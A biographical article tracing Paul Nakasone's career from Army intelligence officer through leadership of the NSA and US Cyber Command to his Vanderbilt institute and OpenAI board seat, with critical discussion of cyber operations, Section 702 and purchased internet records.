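# Paul Nakasone: from Army intelligence officer to NSA director and OpenAI board member

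## Education, Army intelligence posts and command of Army Cyber Command, 1986–2018

Paul Miki Nakasone (born 19 November 1963) is a retired four-star general of the United States Army and a career intelligence officer. From May 2018 to February 2024 he simultaneously led the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, and US Cyber Command, the military command that defends Pentagon networks and conducts operations against foreign ones. He then became founding director of Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security and joined the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Most of the dates below come from the questionnaire he completed for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2018) after President Trump nominated him to run the NSA.

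- 1986: commission as an Army intelligence officer
- 1991–1994 and 1997–1999: intelligence units in South Korea
- 1999–2002: intelligence planner on the Joint Staff at the Pentagon
- 2002–2004: commander of an intelligence battalion at Fort Gordon, Georgia
- 2005–2006: chief of intelligence plans at the coalition headquarters in Iraq
- 2007–2010: commander of the NSA's Meade Operations Center
- 2010–2011: executive assistant to the head of US Cyber Command
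- 2012–2013: senior intelligence posts in Afghanistan
- 2014–2016: commander of the Cyber National Mission Force
- October 2016–April 2018: commander of Army Cyber Command
- May 2018–February 2024: director of the NSA and commander of US Cyber Command
- From 2024: Vanderbilt University and the OpenAI board

### What the NSA and US Cyber Command do

Nakasone described the NSA's two jobs in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Paul Nakasone, USA* (2018). The agency collects signals intelligence, which is drawn from intercepted communications and electronic signals. It also protects the American systems that carry military and classified information, so that nobody can collect such intelligence on the United States.

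US Cyber Command is part of the armed forces. According to *US Cyber Command’s First Decade*, by the command's own historian, Warner, it defends the Pentagon's networks, supports commanders in the field with operations against enemy networks, and defends the country against major cyberattacks.

Spying on a network and disrupting it both start with access to someone else's computers. The Record's *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat* describes the difference this way: "One listens. The other talks back." Suppose an American team can read the messages on a server that a hostile group uses. A spy would leave the server running and keep reading, perhaps for years. A military operator may want to shut it down on the day of a battle, but the group would then notice and move elsewhere, and the Americans would lose both their access and any intelligence they would have gained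 from it later.

Intelligence agencies and military commands also need different tools. An intelligence agency pays for expensive tools that stay hidden, while a military command may need something quick that people without computer science degrees can operate, and it sometimes wants the target to know who was responsible. When the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Nakasone whether he could run wartime operations effectively with only the NSA's infrastructure and tools, he answered no.

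One officer nonetheless leads both organisations, an arrangement called the dual-hat. Supporters argue that the two need the same access and the same scarce experts, and that a single leader can settle their conflicts quickly. Critics argue that this leader has to decide disputes between two halves of his own job and has limited time for each. In 2018 Nakasone told the committee that the dual-hat had made for a close partnership and that ending it too early could slow operations. He also conceded that if it lasted too long, each organisation might take on fewer challenges than it otherwise would. Congress had already set six conditions for a split. The Senate confirmed Nakasone that April, and the dispute over whether to end the dual-hat continued after he took office.

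### Education and early intelligence work

Nakasone grew up in White Bear Lake, Minnesota, and attended Saint John's University in nearby Collegeville. He received his commission there through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, according to his official NSA biography, *Paul M. Nakasone*. His father, Edwin, was at Pearl Harbor as a 14-year-old, according to the Army's chief of staff in Army Times' *New commander at Army Cyber Command*. Edwin later served in the Army's Military Intelligence Service and retired as a colonel.

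Nakasone later earned three master's degrees, none in computer science. They came from the University of Southern California (in systems management), the Defense Intelligence College and the Army War College. His year at the Defense Intelligence College, 1990–91, was professional training in intelligence, and his year at the War College, 2006–07, was the usual preparation for senior rank.

He spent more than four years in South Korea over two tours. During the first, he worked on plans and targets at the headquarters of the Eighth Army, the main American ground force there. He then moved to the 2nd Infantry Division's intelligence battalion and commanded one of its companies for a year. He returned in 1997 as a plans officer in an intelligence brigade and later became an operations officer there.

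By 2016 Nakasone had been the senior intelligence officer at battalion, division and corps level, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Cyber welcomes new commander* (2016). At each level, that officer tells the commander what the enemy has and what it will probably do next, but the scale differs. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, and its intelligence officer thinks about the next few hours or days, such as who is in the village ahead and which road is safe. A division has ten thousand soldiers or more, and its intelligence officer decides where to direct its collection teams. A corps commands several divisions, so its intelligence officer looks weeks ahead and relies heavily on national agencies such as the NSA.

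Nakasone held an intelligence post with the 24th Infantry Division at Fort Riley, Kansas, in 2004–05, then spent a year in Iraq running intelligence planning for the multinational force. From June 2012 he directed an information centre in Afghanistan, and afterwards became intelligence chief at the headquarters that ran the coalition's day-to-day operations. In these jobs he mostly used what the NSA produced. By 2018 he had also served inside the agency three times, and he called himself "both a generator and consumer of NSA intelligence products" at his confirmation hearing (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Nomination of Lieutenant General Paul M. Nakasone, U.S. Army*, 2018).

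When al-Qaeda attacked the United States in September 2001, Nakasone was two years into his posting as an intelligence planner on the Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior officers. He moved towards digital work gradually after that. He took over the battalion at Fort Gordon in June 2002, then went back to conventional Army intelligence at Fort Riley and in Iraq. He did not reach the Meade Operations Center, at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, until 2007. In March 2018 he claimed ten years of planning, leading and executing operations in cyberspace, which puts the start at about 2008. If the attacks led to this change, it was most likely because the long counter-terrorism war that followed required intercepted communications. That is an inference from the order of his posts, and he may have had other reasons.

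### The design of US Cyber Command

General Keith Alexander had directed the NSA since 2005 and had argued for creating a military cyber command. He and the other planners faced a problem that began in the 1990s, when the Pentagon moved much of its routine business onto the open internet because it was cheaper than running special systems. Anyone on the internet could then try to break in. In 1998, administrators found a series of intrusions into government systems, which investigators named Moonlight Maze.

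The Pentagon had responded by setting up small units and reshuffling them. By 2004 one unit handled defence, under the head of the agency that runs military communications, and another handled attack, under the director of the NSA. Both belonged to US Strategic Command. Officers trying to evict an intruder therefore worked for a different general from the officers who might know the intruder's own networks.

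In June 2009 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, ordered the two units merged under one commander, still subordinate to Strategic Command, and said he preferred to put the new organisation at Fort Meade beside the NSA. This was a middle course between leaving the units to grow separately and creating a full combatant command, equal in standing to the ones that run American forces in the Middle East or Europe. The merged command began work in May 2010, with Alexander in charge of both it and the NSA. The location gave a new and rather empty organisation the NSA's expertise from the start, but it also brought in the conflict between listening and disrupting.

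The quick start left the command short of staff. Warner puts the combined staff at just over 500 posts, while headquarters was projected to need more than 900 within two years. Alexander's successor, Admiral Michael Rogers, later told Congress that the builders had cut "manning to the bone" and sacrificed support functions to get missions going. The command's early aims were also narrower than its later ones. In *Commander Discusses a Decade of DOD Cyber Power* (Lopez, 2020), Nakasone recalled that the first vision "focused heavily on the defense of the military's networks" because espionage was then the main threat.

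Nakasone seems to have helped build the command, but it is hard to tell how much of the design, or which features, were his. He was at Fort Meade throughout, commanding the Meade Operations Center, and became Alexander's executive assistant in June 2010, a month after the command opened. InformationWeek's *Four Horsemen of Cyber Reunite at the RSA Conference* names him as one of four key players in the command's evolution, with Timothy White of the Navy, Stephen Davis of the Air Force and Jen Easterly, a fellow Army officer who later ran the government's civilian cyber-defence agency. Warner credits Alexander with the advocacy and Gates with the decision. Staff officers write the papers that inform such decisions, but they are rarely credited with particular ideas.

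After that year he returned to the Joint Staff as a deputy director, first for information and cyberspace policy and later for trans-regional policy. By his own account, he regularly attended National Security Council meetings. Five years later, the council's approval process delayed the most important operation under his command.

### The Cyber National Mission Force and Army Cyber Command

By 2013 Cyber Command and its service branches had about eleven thousand people, but each service trained and organised them in its own way, and nobody could say how much fighting capacity they had in total. The remedy was the Cyber Mission Force, a set of 133 standard teams with 6,187 posts.

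| Kind of team | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| National mission teams and their support teams | 13 and 8 | Defend the country against attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Combat mission teams and their support teams | 27 and 17 | Support military commanders' operations |
| Cyber protection teams | 68 | Defend military networks and key systems |

The Cyber National Mission Force, which the command set up in early 2014, took charge of the national work. It nominally had 39 teams, made up of the 21 in the first row and 18 of the protection teams. Nakasone became its second commander in May 2014. A photograph caption in U.S. Cyber Command's *CNMF Change of Command* (2016) gives 20 September 2016 as the date he handed it to White. Rogers described the force's purpose to the Senate as covering the defence of critical infrastructure against malicious activity, including activity "of significant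 consequence", according to C4ISRNET's *Army Cyber Command names new commander* (2016).

The public knows little about what the force did in those two years. Nakasone told senators only that he had led several responses to intrusions on the Pentagon's unclassified networks. The force was still being built while he commanded it. The services finished creating its teams in 2016 and did not bring them all to full capability until mid-2018.

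On 14 October 2016 Nakasone became the third commander of Army Cyber Command, where he had been deputy commander for operations in 2013–14. The command, founded in 2010, runs and defends the Army's networks and supplies teams to US Cyber Command. Its commander also heads a joint headquarters that conducts operations for commanders elsewhere in the military. The Army's share was 41 standard teams, one more than the next-largest service share, and it was adding 21 protection teams in the National Guard and Reserve.

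Kimmons (2016) reported in *Army Cyber committed to surpassing recent milestones* that Nakasone described his priorities to an audience in Virginia three weeks into the job. His first priority was defending networks, data and weapons systems ("There's nothing more important"). His second was the ability to act against enemies, defensively and offensively, and his third was designing capabilities for future wars. The work was often mundane and included new routers and switches, Windows 10, and security controls on more than a million devices. About 300 soldiers were due to take the first run of a new cyber training course that year.

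Much of the progress he described that day was made under his predecessor, Lieutenant General Edward Cardon, who had overseen the initial build of the 41 teams and the creation of a separate cyber career branch. Nakasone's job was to get those teams ready. In March 2018 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that only four of the 133 teams across all the services had yet to reach full capability, and that they would do so by the end of June, three months early. Warner's history confirms the timing. Nakasone added that full capability on this measure was not the end goal, and that training and keeping skilled people remained a challenge for every service.

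At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing the same month, Senator Kamala Harris asked Nakasone whether he had dealt at Army Cyber Command with insider threats, meaning damage by people with legitimate access. The NSA had suffered several such breaches. He replied that his command was very vigilant about threats to its networks and data but that he could not think of a specific example, which suggests that his experience with insider threats was limited.

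### Joint Task Force-Ares and the Islamic State's media

As head of Army Cyber Command, Nakasone also led Joint Task Force-Ares, which US Cyber Command set up in 2016 to disrupt the Islamic State's online activity. The group recruited and spread its message through encrypted apps, social media, online magazines and videos, as WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* recounts. Cyber Command had attacked the group's servers before, but replacements kept appearing. Ares was supposed to attack them in a sustained campaign. It also supported coalition forces on the battlefield, and History News Network's *National Security Archive Releases USCYBERCOM documents* (2020) notes that this role remains almost entirely classified.

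Accounts differ on when Nakasone took charge. History News Network calls him the original commander of Ares, but the Army's own notice gives 14 October 2016 as the date he assumed command. The notice is the better evidence because it was issued that day, and because the orders creating the unit went to the head of Army Cyber Command in May and June, when Cardon still held the post. The date affects how much credit Nakasone should get for the media campaign. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, uses declassified papers to show that planners had written the concept for the campaign by 12 September. It was authorised on 8 November, 25 days after Nakasone took command, so he carried out a plan that others had largely drawn up.

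Getting permission was the hard part. Cyber Command already had authority to act in Iraq and Syria, where American forces were fighting. But the Islamic State's media ran on computers around the world, some of them in allied countries, and acting there required agreement between government departments and approval from the White House. Intelligence agencies also objected. Ashton Carter, then defence secretary, later complained that when Cyber Command had something useful, the agencies "tended to delay or try to prevent its use" for fear of losing what they could collect.

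The National Security Council's senior committee deliberated long enough to delay some missions, and objections from other agencies kept Cyber Command from carrying out part of the operation as designed. The delay reduced effectiveness, according to declassified documents that The Defense Post reported on, which give no details. Nakasone and his staff could do little about the delay, and it is hard to say the reviewers were wrong to take their time over operations on an ally's territory.

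Operation Glowing Symphony, the campaign against the media network, began one night in November 2016. The group had carelessly run most of its media through about ten accounts and servers, and Ares took control of them within hours. Nakasone said afterwards that he knew within the first 60 minutes that it was working. His teams continued the operation with help from partner countries, and it was still under way in July 2017. A Cyber Command review called it the most complex offensive operation the command had yet undertaken.

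Cyber Command concluded that it had "successfully contested ISIS in the information domain" by using up the group's time and resources, according to Al Arabiya's *US military declassified documents claim ‘success’ in hacking ISIS* (2020). The claim is modest and believable, but the command was assessing its own operation. The best outside evidence on whether the effect lasted is a study of English-language extremist activity on Twitter by Audrey Alexander of George Washington University. Activity rose and collapsed in cycles until November 2016, then dropped sharply and had not recovered when her data ended in April 2017. Martelle treats this as an intriguing correlation, which seems right, because the data cover only one platform, one language and about five months after the operation began.

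Carter was harsher, writing that he was "largely disappointed in Cyber Command's effectiveness against ISIS" and that it "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques". Warner objects that Carter left office in January 2017, just as the ground offensive was gathering pace, and cites a kinder remark by Carter about the effort against the group's online presence. But in that remark Carter was praising countermessaging, which means publishing material to rebut propaganda, rather than breaking into the network that distributes it. Generals in the field thought better of the cyber work, although Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition in Iraq and Syria, described one supporting operation that took weeks to plan and produced benefits for about a week.

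In early 2020 Nakasone told Congress that the Islamic State mostly published plain text, struggled to produce anything outside Arabic, and had retreated to less popular messaging apps. He acknowledged in the same testimony that losing its territory had made it harder for the group to operate online. Ares appears to have disrupted the group's online operations in the first months, but nobody has shown publicly how much of the later decline was due to Ares and how much to the armies that took Mosul and Raqqa.

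Ares shaped how others saw him when he was considered for the NSA job. Greenberg (2018), in *The Next NSA Chief is More Used to Cyberwar than Spy Games*, suggested that he might be the first holder of both posts to be more comfortable with Cyber Command than with the NSA. That is fair for the years after 2010, when most of his jobs were in military cyber work, but it leaves out the two decades of intelligence work before them and the fact that the directorship would be his fourth assignment at the agency.

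## Leading the NSA and US Cyber Command, 2018–2024

The Senate confirmed Nakasone by unanimous voice vote on 24 April 2018, as Knapp reported in *Senate confirms new head of Cyber Command, NSA*. Newly promoted to four-star general, he took over the NSA and Cyber Command from Rogers on 4 May and led them until 2 February 2024. At his confirmation hearing, he had said of China, Russia and other states that hacked the United States, "They don't fear us", according to Fox Business' *Senate confirms new director of National Security Agency*. He wanted the country to impose consequences on them.

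### Persistent engagement and the 2018 election

Apart from its counter-terrorism work, Cyber Command had spent its first eight years mostly guarding the Pentagon's networks and preparing for a major attack. In *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations*, Nakasone (2019) argued that rivals were doing damage through smaller operations. They stole government personnel files, disrupted banks and interfered in elections, keeping each operation below the level that would bring a military response. A force that waits for a major attack may wait indefinitely while the damage from smaller ones accumulates.

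He also had a technical reason. The command used to prepare access to a target and save it for a chosen moment, but computers change constantly in normal use, so saved access may not work when needed. His alternative, persistent engagement, meant operating against foreign hackers all the time, on foreign networks, before they reached American ones. He compared it to a navy that patrols the seas instead of staying in port.

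Cyber Command published the idea in March 2018, while Rogers was still in charge, but Nakasone had more authority to act on it. Slow White House approvals had held up Joint Task Force-Ares. In August 2018, a presidential order gave Cyber Command more freedom to act below the level of armed conflict. Congress also classed clandestine operations of this kind as traditional military activity. When the Biden administration reviewed the order in 2022, Nakasone told lawmakers that he would adjust but that significant changes could affect the command, The Record reported.

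When Nakasone arrived, the White House and Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, told him that his priority was protecting that November's midterm elections. Officials described what followed in a Washington Post report carried by the Los Angeles Times (2019). In July he formed the Russia Small Group, with 75 to 80 people from both organisations. From October, American operatives sent messages to Russian internet trolls and military hackers to let them know that the United States knew their real names. On election day and for about a day afterwards, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff had posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 election. The officials wanted to keep the company from casting doubt on the results while votes were being counted.

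Russian sources confirm an attack but disagree about how much harm it did. The Federal News Agency, which journalists have tied to the same operation, said an attack on 5 November disabled two hard drives at its office and erased data on servers it rented in Sweden and Estonia. The agency stayed online and called the attack a "complete failure", according to Meduza's *News agency tied to Russia's ‘troll factory’ says it was targeted* (2019). BBC Russian's sources inside the company said the Americans had wiped the servers of its US department, as Global Voices recounted in *USCYBERCOM attack gives Russian legislators new justification for tighter internet controls* (2019).

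It is much harder to say whether the operation protected the election. Senator Mike Rounds credited Cyber Command with preventing "some very serious cyber incursions". Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor without access to the details, thought such an operation would be more annoying than deterring. *More Aggressive and Less Ambitious* (Rovner, 2020) points out that outsiders do not know what Russia was planning that year or how hard it tried. US officials judged the Russian campaign less aggressive than the one in 2016, but that could reflect either American pressure or less Russian interest in a midterm.

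Nakasone made election defence a standing task. He reported more than two dozen operations around the 2020 election, including 11 hunt forward operations in nine countries, according to The Hill's *Cyber Command chief says dozens of cyber operations carried out*.

### Hunt forward operations and Ukraine

In a hunt forward operation, an American team goes to a partner country at its invitation and searches its networks for intruders. U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber 101* calls these operations strictly defensive. The host gets help removing the intruders, and the Americans see tools that Russia or China may later use against the United States. If the command then publishes samples of the malware, security companies can block it and the attacker has to build a replacement.

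In a Foreign Affairs article, Nakasone and his senior adviser gave the example of a team's visit to Montenegro in October 2019 (Nakasone and Sulmeyer, 2020). Montenegro had faced more Russian harassment since joining NATO, and the team hoped to learn something useful for the American election a year later.

The programme grew quickly. Major General William Hartman, who led the Cyber National Mission Force, counted 28 operations in 16 countries by May 2022, according to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Sent Cyber Team to Lithuania Over Russia Hacking Threat*. Nakasone reported 40 deployments to 21 countries in his *Posture Statement of General Paul M. Nakasone* (2023), and by that December the Cyber National Mission Force (2023) put the total at more than 55, in 27 countries. These are the command's own figures, and they measure activity. In July 2022 Nakasone reportedly spoke of 50 operations in 16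 countries, but 50 was probably the approximate number of networks the teams had searched.

The mission to Ukraine is the best corroborated by outside sources. Before Russia's full-scale invasion, the command sent its largest team up to that time, made up of Navy and Marine Corps operators. Cyber National Mission Force's *Before the Invasion* (2022) dates the work from December 2021 to March 2022, though Hartman said the team left in February. Ukrainian officials told The Record that the two countries' specialists had secretly removed dozens of pieces of Russian malware from critical networks in the weeks before the invasion. They also credited Ukraine's own years of work on its defences. The officials had reason to be generous because Ukraine depended on American support, but they were among the few outsiders who knew what the teams had found.

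That June, Nakasone told Sky News that the United States had conducted "offensive, defensive, [and] information operations" in support of Ukraine. Russia's foreign ministry threatened a "firm and resolute" response, and the White House denied that he had contradicted its policy of avoiding direct conflict with Russia. He stood by the remark a month later, according to The Record's *Cyber Command chief stands by comments on 'offensive' operations against Russia*. Zero Day's *What It Means that the U.S. Is Conducting Offensive Cyber Operations* asked whether people had misread him, but outsiders cannot settle that because he never said what the operations were.

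### Ransomware and the problem of measuring results

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment. The government had mostly treated them as a matter for the police until 2021, when attacks disrupted the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline and the software firm Kaseya. That December Nakasone acknowledged for the first time that the military had acted against such groups, saying "we have taken actions and we have imposed costs", but he declined to name them. Riley, in *Cyber Command boss acknowledges US military actions against ransomware groups*, cited reports that Cyber Command had tried to knock out TrickBot, a network of infected computers, before the 2020 election, and later helped divert traffic from the website of a gang called REvil.

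Lonergan and Zabierek (2021), in *Cyber Command Is in the Ransomware Game*, accepted that the military should act against the most serious threats but objected to how little it disclosed. Gangs often disappear and return under new names, so outsiders cannot tell whether the military caused a particular disappearance. They also asked what Cyber Command would neglect to take on criminals, a fair question given that Nakasone had told Congress earlier that year that his 133 teams were not enough.

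In July 2022 Nakasone said that ransomware attacks had fallen, which he attributed to Russians being busy with Ukraine. Some industry experts disputed that attacks had fallen.

Similar doubts apply to persistent engagement as a whole. In its 2018 plan, Cyber Command promised to deter adversaries, meaning to persuade them not to attack. Rovner noticed that Nakasone and Sulmeyer did not use the word "deterrence" in their article two years later and promised only to make attacks harder to carry out. He thought this was sensible because cyber operations are a poor way to frighten governments. Nakasone mentioned deterrence again in his 2023 testimony, as part of the Pentagon's national strategy. The evidence for disruption is much better than the evidence for deterrence, since trolls lost working time and Russian malware became public.

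Critics also worried about escalation. An American team inside a Russian network may only be watching, but the Russians could think it was preparing an attack and respond in kind. Nakasone answered that the command assessed the risks before each operation, and that "inaction poses its own risks", as SecurityWeek quoted him. Lonergan and Zabierek noted that many scholars had found little evidence of escalation in cyberspace, which supports him so far. It is harder to dismiss Rovner's narrower worry that tactics that are fairly safe in peacetime could be dangerous in a crisis between great powers.

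Rovner also complained that the command had not said how it would know whether the policy was working. In 2023 Nakasone proposed judging it by how far foreign adversaries failed to achieve their strategic objectives. The NSA may know what those objectives were, but the public does not and so cannot apply the standard.

### SolarWinds, private industry and the AI Security Center

In December 2020 the US government learned that hackers had inserted malicious code into software from SolarWinds, whose products thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. Customers had installed the code through a routine download. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Private companies exposed both this operation and, soon afterwards, a second campaign against Microsoft's email servers, according to CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital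 espionage at home, NSA boss says*.

Nakasone set up a joint NSA and Cyber Command team that located the affected software on Pentagon networks, disconnected it and looked for intruders. In his *Posture Statement of General Paul M. Nakasone* (2021), he told Congress that after almost 100 days of work the team had found no compromise of those networks. Other federal departments were compromised.

At the same hearing, the chairman asked whether adversaries were exploiting a gap between civilian and military authorities. Nakasone replied that "we can't see all of the dots". Michigan Public (2021) explained that the attackers had worked through computers inside the United States, where the NSA may not collect intelligence. Companies that could see the intrusions had legal and commercial reasons not to tell the government. Nakasone also said that his authorities were "rightly outside of the country",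 according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. So he was describing a gap without asking for power to monitor Americans' networks.

The blind spot explains why the Americans could not follow the hackers once they were inside the country, but not why there was no warning from abroad. The argument for operating on foreign networks was that Cyber Command would learn of attacks before they arrived. In 2020 it was watching Russia especially closely because of the election, yet it missed one of the most serious Russian intrusions of the period.

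Nakasone responded by working more closely with companies. In 2019 he had created a Cybersecurity Directorate at the NSA, and its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center exchanged advice and technical findings with private firms. Cyber Command had a similar programme called Under Advisement. Nakasone credited it with several operational successes but did not describe them publicly.

In September 2023 he announced an AI Security Center inside the Collaboration Center to bring together the NSA's work on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. The new center would use foreign intelligence to identify threats, and would develop guidance and evaluation methods with industry, universities and other agencies. Its stated aim was the secure use of AI in national security systems and by defence contractors. Nakasone started the center but left four months later, so he deserves little credit for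 what it has achieved since.

### Section 702 and purchased internet records

Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. If a foreign target writes to an American, the American's messages end up in the database as well. Most of the political argument is about whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages.

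Nakasone said in January 2023 that the law gave the government irreplaceable insight into cyber and terrorist threats. The Record reported that he also defended the searches, predicting that the FBI would show it used them to identify victims of hacking. He kept arguing for renewal after he retired.

The FBI was responsible for most of the documented misuse. A court opinion that the government released in May 2023 recorded more than 278,000 improper searches over several years, including searches for people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, people arrested at the 2020 racial justice protests, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Nakasone did not run the FBI, so these searches reveal little about his management of the NSA, but they weaken his case for leaving the search rules unchanged. A law can be indispensable for watching foreigners and still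 need a judge to approve searches for Americans. A majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, took roughly that position in September 2023.

In a letter of 11 December 2023 to Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, Nakasone confirmed that the NSA bought netflow data from commercial brokers. Netflow data records which machines exchanged traffic and when, without the content of messages, but KTVZ quoted Nakasone as writing that some of it was "related to wholly domestic internet communications". He added that the agency did not buy location data from Americans' phones or from car systems in the United States. Wyden published the letter in January 2024, along with one from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, as Nextgov reported in *NSA illegally purchases Americans’ internet data without a warrant, senator says* (2024).

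Wyden (2024) objected that the government would need a court order to demand such records from a communications company, but avoided that requirement by buying them. The records could show that someone had contacted a suicide hotline or sought abortion pills. He also argued that the purchases were probably unlawful, because the Federal Trade Commission had just held that brokers needed people's informed consent to sell sensitive location data. This argument is weaker because, as he acknowledged, the order covered only location data and he was extending its reasoning to internet records. The NSA replied that the data had significant value for national security and cybersecurity, and that it used the data sparingly and took steps to limit what it collected on Americans, according to Reuters' *US National Security Agency buys web browsing data without warrant, letter shows* (2024).

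The secrecy is difficult to defend. The Pentagon told Wyden about the purchases in March 2021. In May he asked it to clear the information for release, and it refused, although the information was unclassified. The process took nearly three years, and the Pentagon relented only after he blocked the confirmation of Nakasone's successor. Also in March 2021, Nakasone told senators about his blind spot inside the United States. The purchased records of domestic traffic gave the NSA a partial view of networks it could not lawfully monitor itself, though they would not have closed the blind spot. Nobody mentioned them in the public debate about it.

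### Keeping the dual-hat

In 2018 Nakasone had no set opinion on whether one person should keep leading both the NSA and Cyber Command, and he promised a study, according to Defense Daily. By 2023 he was firmly in favour, telling Congress that the successes against election interference and ransomware depended on the two being aligned, and that separate leaders would make the work "more costly and less decisive".

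Nakasone could cite a 2022 review commissioned by the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. Joseph Dunford, a retired Marine general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led a group of defence and intelligence leaders that found "compelling evidence for retaining the existing structure". Haugh (2024) told the Senate in *Posture Statement of General Timothy D. Haugh* that the two officials and the serving chairman then decided to keep it. Timothy Haugh succeeded Nakasone in both jobs, so much of what the public knows about the review comes from two men whose dual role it endorsed.

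The best argument for the dual-hat arrangement is speed. The Russia Small Group could draw on the NSA's intelligence and Cyber Command's operators without two chiefs having to negotiate. This shows that the arrangement can work well, but two leaders who cooperated might have done as well, and nobody could test that while one man held both posts.

Cyber Command had also become less dependent on the NSA. Its budget was about $605 million in fiscal year 2021, and by 2024 Congress had given it control of more than $2 billion. It was building its own platform for operations. Nakasone's 2018 warning against an early split became somewhat less persuasive as the command grew.

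Persistent engagement added to the old objection that the dual-hat arrangement created conflicts of interest. Rovner had suggested that the NSA could collect evidence on whether Cyber Command's operations were weakening foreign hackers. The NSA was the agency best placed to judge those operations, but its director had also ordered them as head of Cyber Command.

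## Retirement and the Institute of National Security at Vanderbilt

Nakasone handed the NSA and Cyber Command to Haugh at Fort Meade on 2 February 2024. Accounts differ on whether he left the Army on 1 February or 1 April. The February date cannot be right, since he was still in command the next day. The April date comes from College of Saint Benedict and Saint John's University's *Retired General Paul Nakasone ’86 staying busy with new position at Vanderbilt* (2024), which draws on an interview with him. Officers often use up saved leave between leaving their last post and formally retiring, which would explain the two-month gap. The confusion may have started with the NSA (2024), which reported on the day of the handover that he was retiring after 37 years of service.

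At the ceremony Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, gave him the intelligence community's highest award. "I think we got persistent engagement completely right," he had told reporters that week, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA usher in Haugh as new chief* (2024), adding that before 2018 the force was "really on the sidelines". That is an odd description, because his own task force took over the Islamic State's media accounts during that period. He also said he was proudest that the two organisations had kept the trust of the American people. Wyden had published the letter about purchased internet records about a week earlier.

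### Section 702 after he left office

Twelve days after the handover, the Washington Post published Nakasone's case for renewing Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. In *What worries me most after five years as leader of the NSA*, Nakasone (2024) wrote that his greatest worry was "a grave mistake" by his own country, not China or Russia. He warned that Congress might let the law expire in April or renew it with "crippling restrictions". The newspaper noted that he had written the column in his official capacity while still in office, so it represented the NSA's position.

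The Senate narrowly missed the midnight deadline, then passed a two-year renewal by 60 votes to 34, Michigan Public reported. President Biden signed it on 20 April. The new law did not require a warrant for searches for Americans' messages, according to Nextgov's *Biden signs extension of controversial spying program into 2026* (2024), so Nakasone got what he wanted. The White House also wanted a renewal, and it is impossible to tell whether his column changed any votes.

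Nakasone tried again in April 2026 as a private citizen, asking in *Avoiding Another 9/11* for a "clean" renewal, meaning one without new limits. He made the familiar arguments that all three branches of government oversee the programme and that it targets particular foreigners instead of collecting in bulk. He also argued that a government that loses a limited power and then suffers a surprise attack may rush to adopt a much broader one. Nakasone was at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, and the Bush administration did secretly start wiretapping without warrants within weeks of the attacks. But this is a reason to have some law in place before a crisis, and it would support a version that required a warrant for searches about Americans equally well.

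Congress let the law lapse at the end of 12 June 2026. Michigan Public reported that collection would continue for now, because a federal court authorises it a year at a time.

### The job at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt, a private research university in Nashville, Tennessee, announced on 8 May 2024 that Nakasone would start on 1 June as founding director of a new national security institute. He also became a research professor in the engineering school and a special adviser to the chancellor, Daniel Diermeier, according to the university's *Retired General Paul Nakasone named founding director of Institute of National Security* (2024). Five weeks after the announcement, OpenAI named him to its board.

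Vanderbilt University originally called the institute the Institute for National Defense and Global Security. That name still appears in *Retired General Paul Nakasone named founding director of Institute for National Defense* (2024), the engineering school's copy of the announcement. The university had renamed it the Institute of National Security by its launch in September.

The title "founding director" probably overstates Nakasone's part in designing the institute. As with the campaign against the Islamic State's media, he took charge of something that other people had largely planned. Vanderbilt began planning the institute in 2023, according to Vanderbilt University's *The Future of National Security Starts Here*. Douglas Adams, a vice dean of engineering, worked out the framework with people inside and outside the university, and Diermeier presented its four aims at a conference that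 spring. Nakasone may still have had some influence. He gave the keynote at the university's 2023 summit while he was running the NSA, and *Vanderbilt launches Institute of National Security* (2024), from the student newspaper The Vanderbilt Hustler, lists him among the institute's first partners.

### His argument about recruits

Nakasone told the College of Saint Benedict and Saint John's University that he was drawn to the job partly because of the age of the people doing national security work. He said 16 times as many of them were over 50 as were under 30. The older group would soon retire, he said, and the younger one would inherit the problems.

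The ratio cannot describe national security as a whole, because the armed forces include so many people in their twenties. He may have meant civilian staff, or some technical group among them. His worry is reasonable even if the true figure is much lower, since an agency that hires few young people will eventually run short of experienced ones.

In 2024 a Biden administration official put the number of unfilled cybersecurity jobs in the United States at about half a million, and Vanderbilt used the remark to promote the institute, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt Institute of National Security launches fall lecture series* (2025). That number includes jobs at banks and software companies as well as in the government. Federal agencies have had particular trouble filling technical posts.

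Nakasone wants universities to do more than supply graduates. He argues that modern threats span academic subjects, and he and Diermeier gave election meddling, pandemics and ransomware as examples. His case for a larger university role, as reported by Defense One (2024), would make universities the next partner of the military's cyber forces. Those forces had worked with infantry against the Islamic State, then with allied governments on hunt forward operations. In 2020 the NSA had the job of monitoring how foreign adversaries sought information on companies' COVID-19 vaccine research, and Nakasone said the practice of sharing findings with private firms began with that work.

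A university can teach technical skills to students who would never have considered government work and introduce them to people who do it. Nakasone also emphasizes motivation. He says he learned the value of service at Saint John's and wants Vanderbilt students to feel the same excitement about it. But a university cannot raise government salaries or shorten the wait for a security clearance, and companies that need the same skills will hire many of the graduates.

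### What the institute has done

The institute opened with an event on 19 September 2024. It aims to educate students and people already in the field, develop solutions with government and industry, bring experts together, and advise national security leaders. Vanderbilt also wants it to become "the most trusted university ecosystem for national security solutions".

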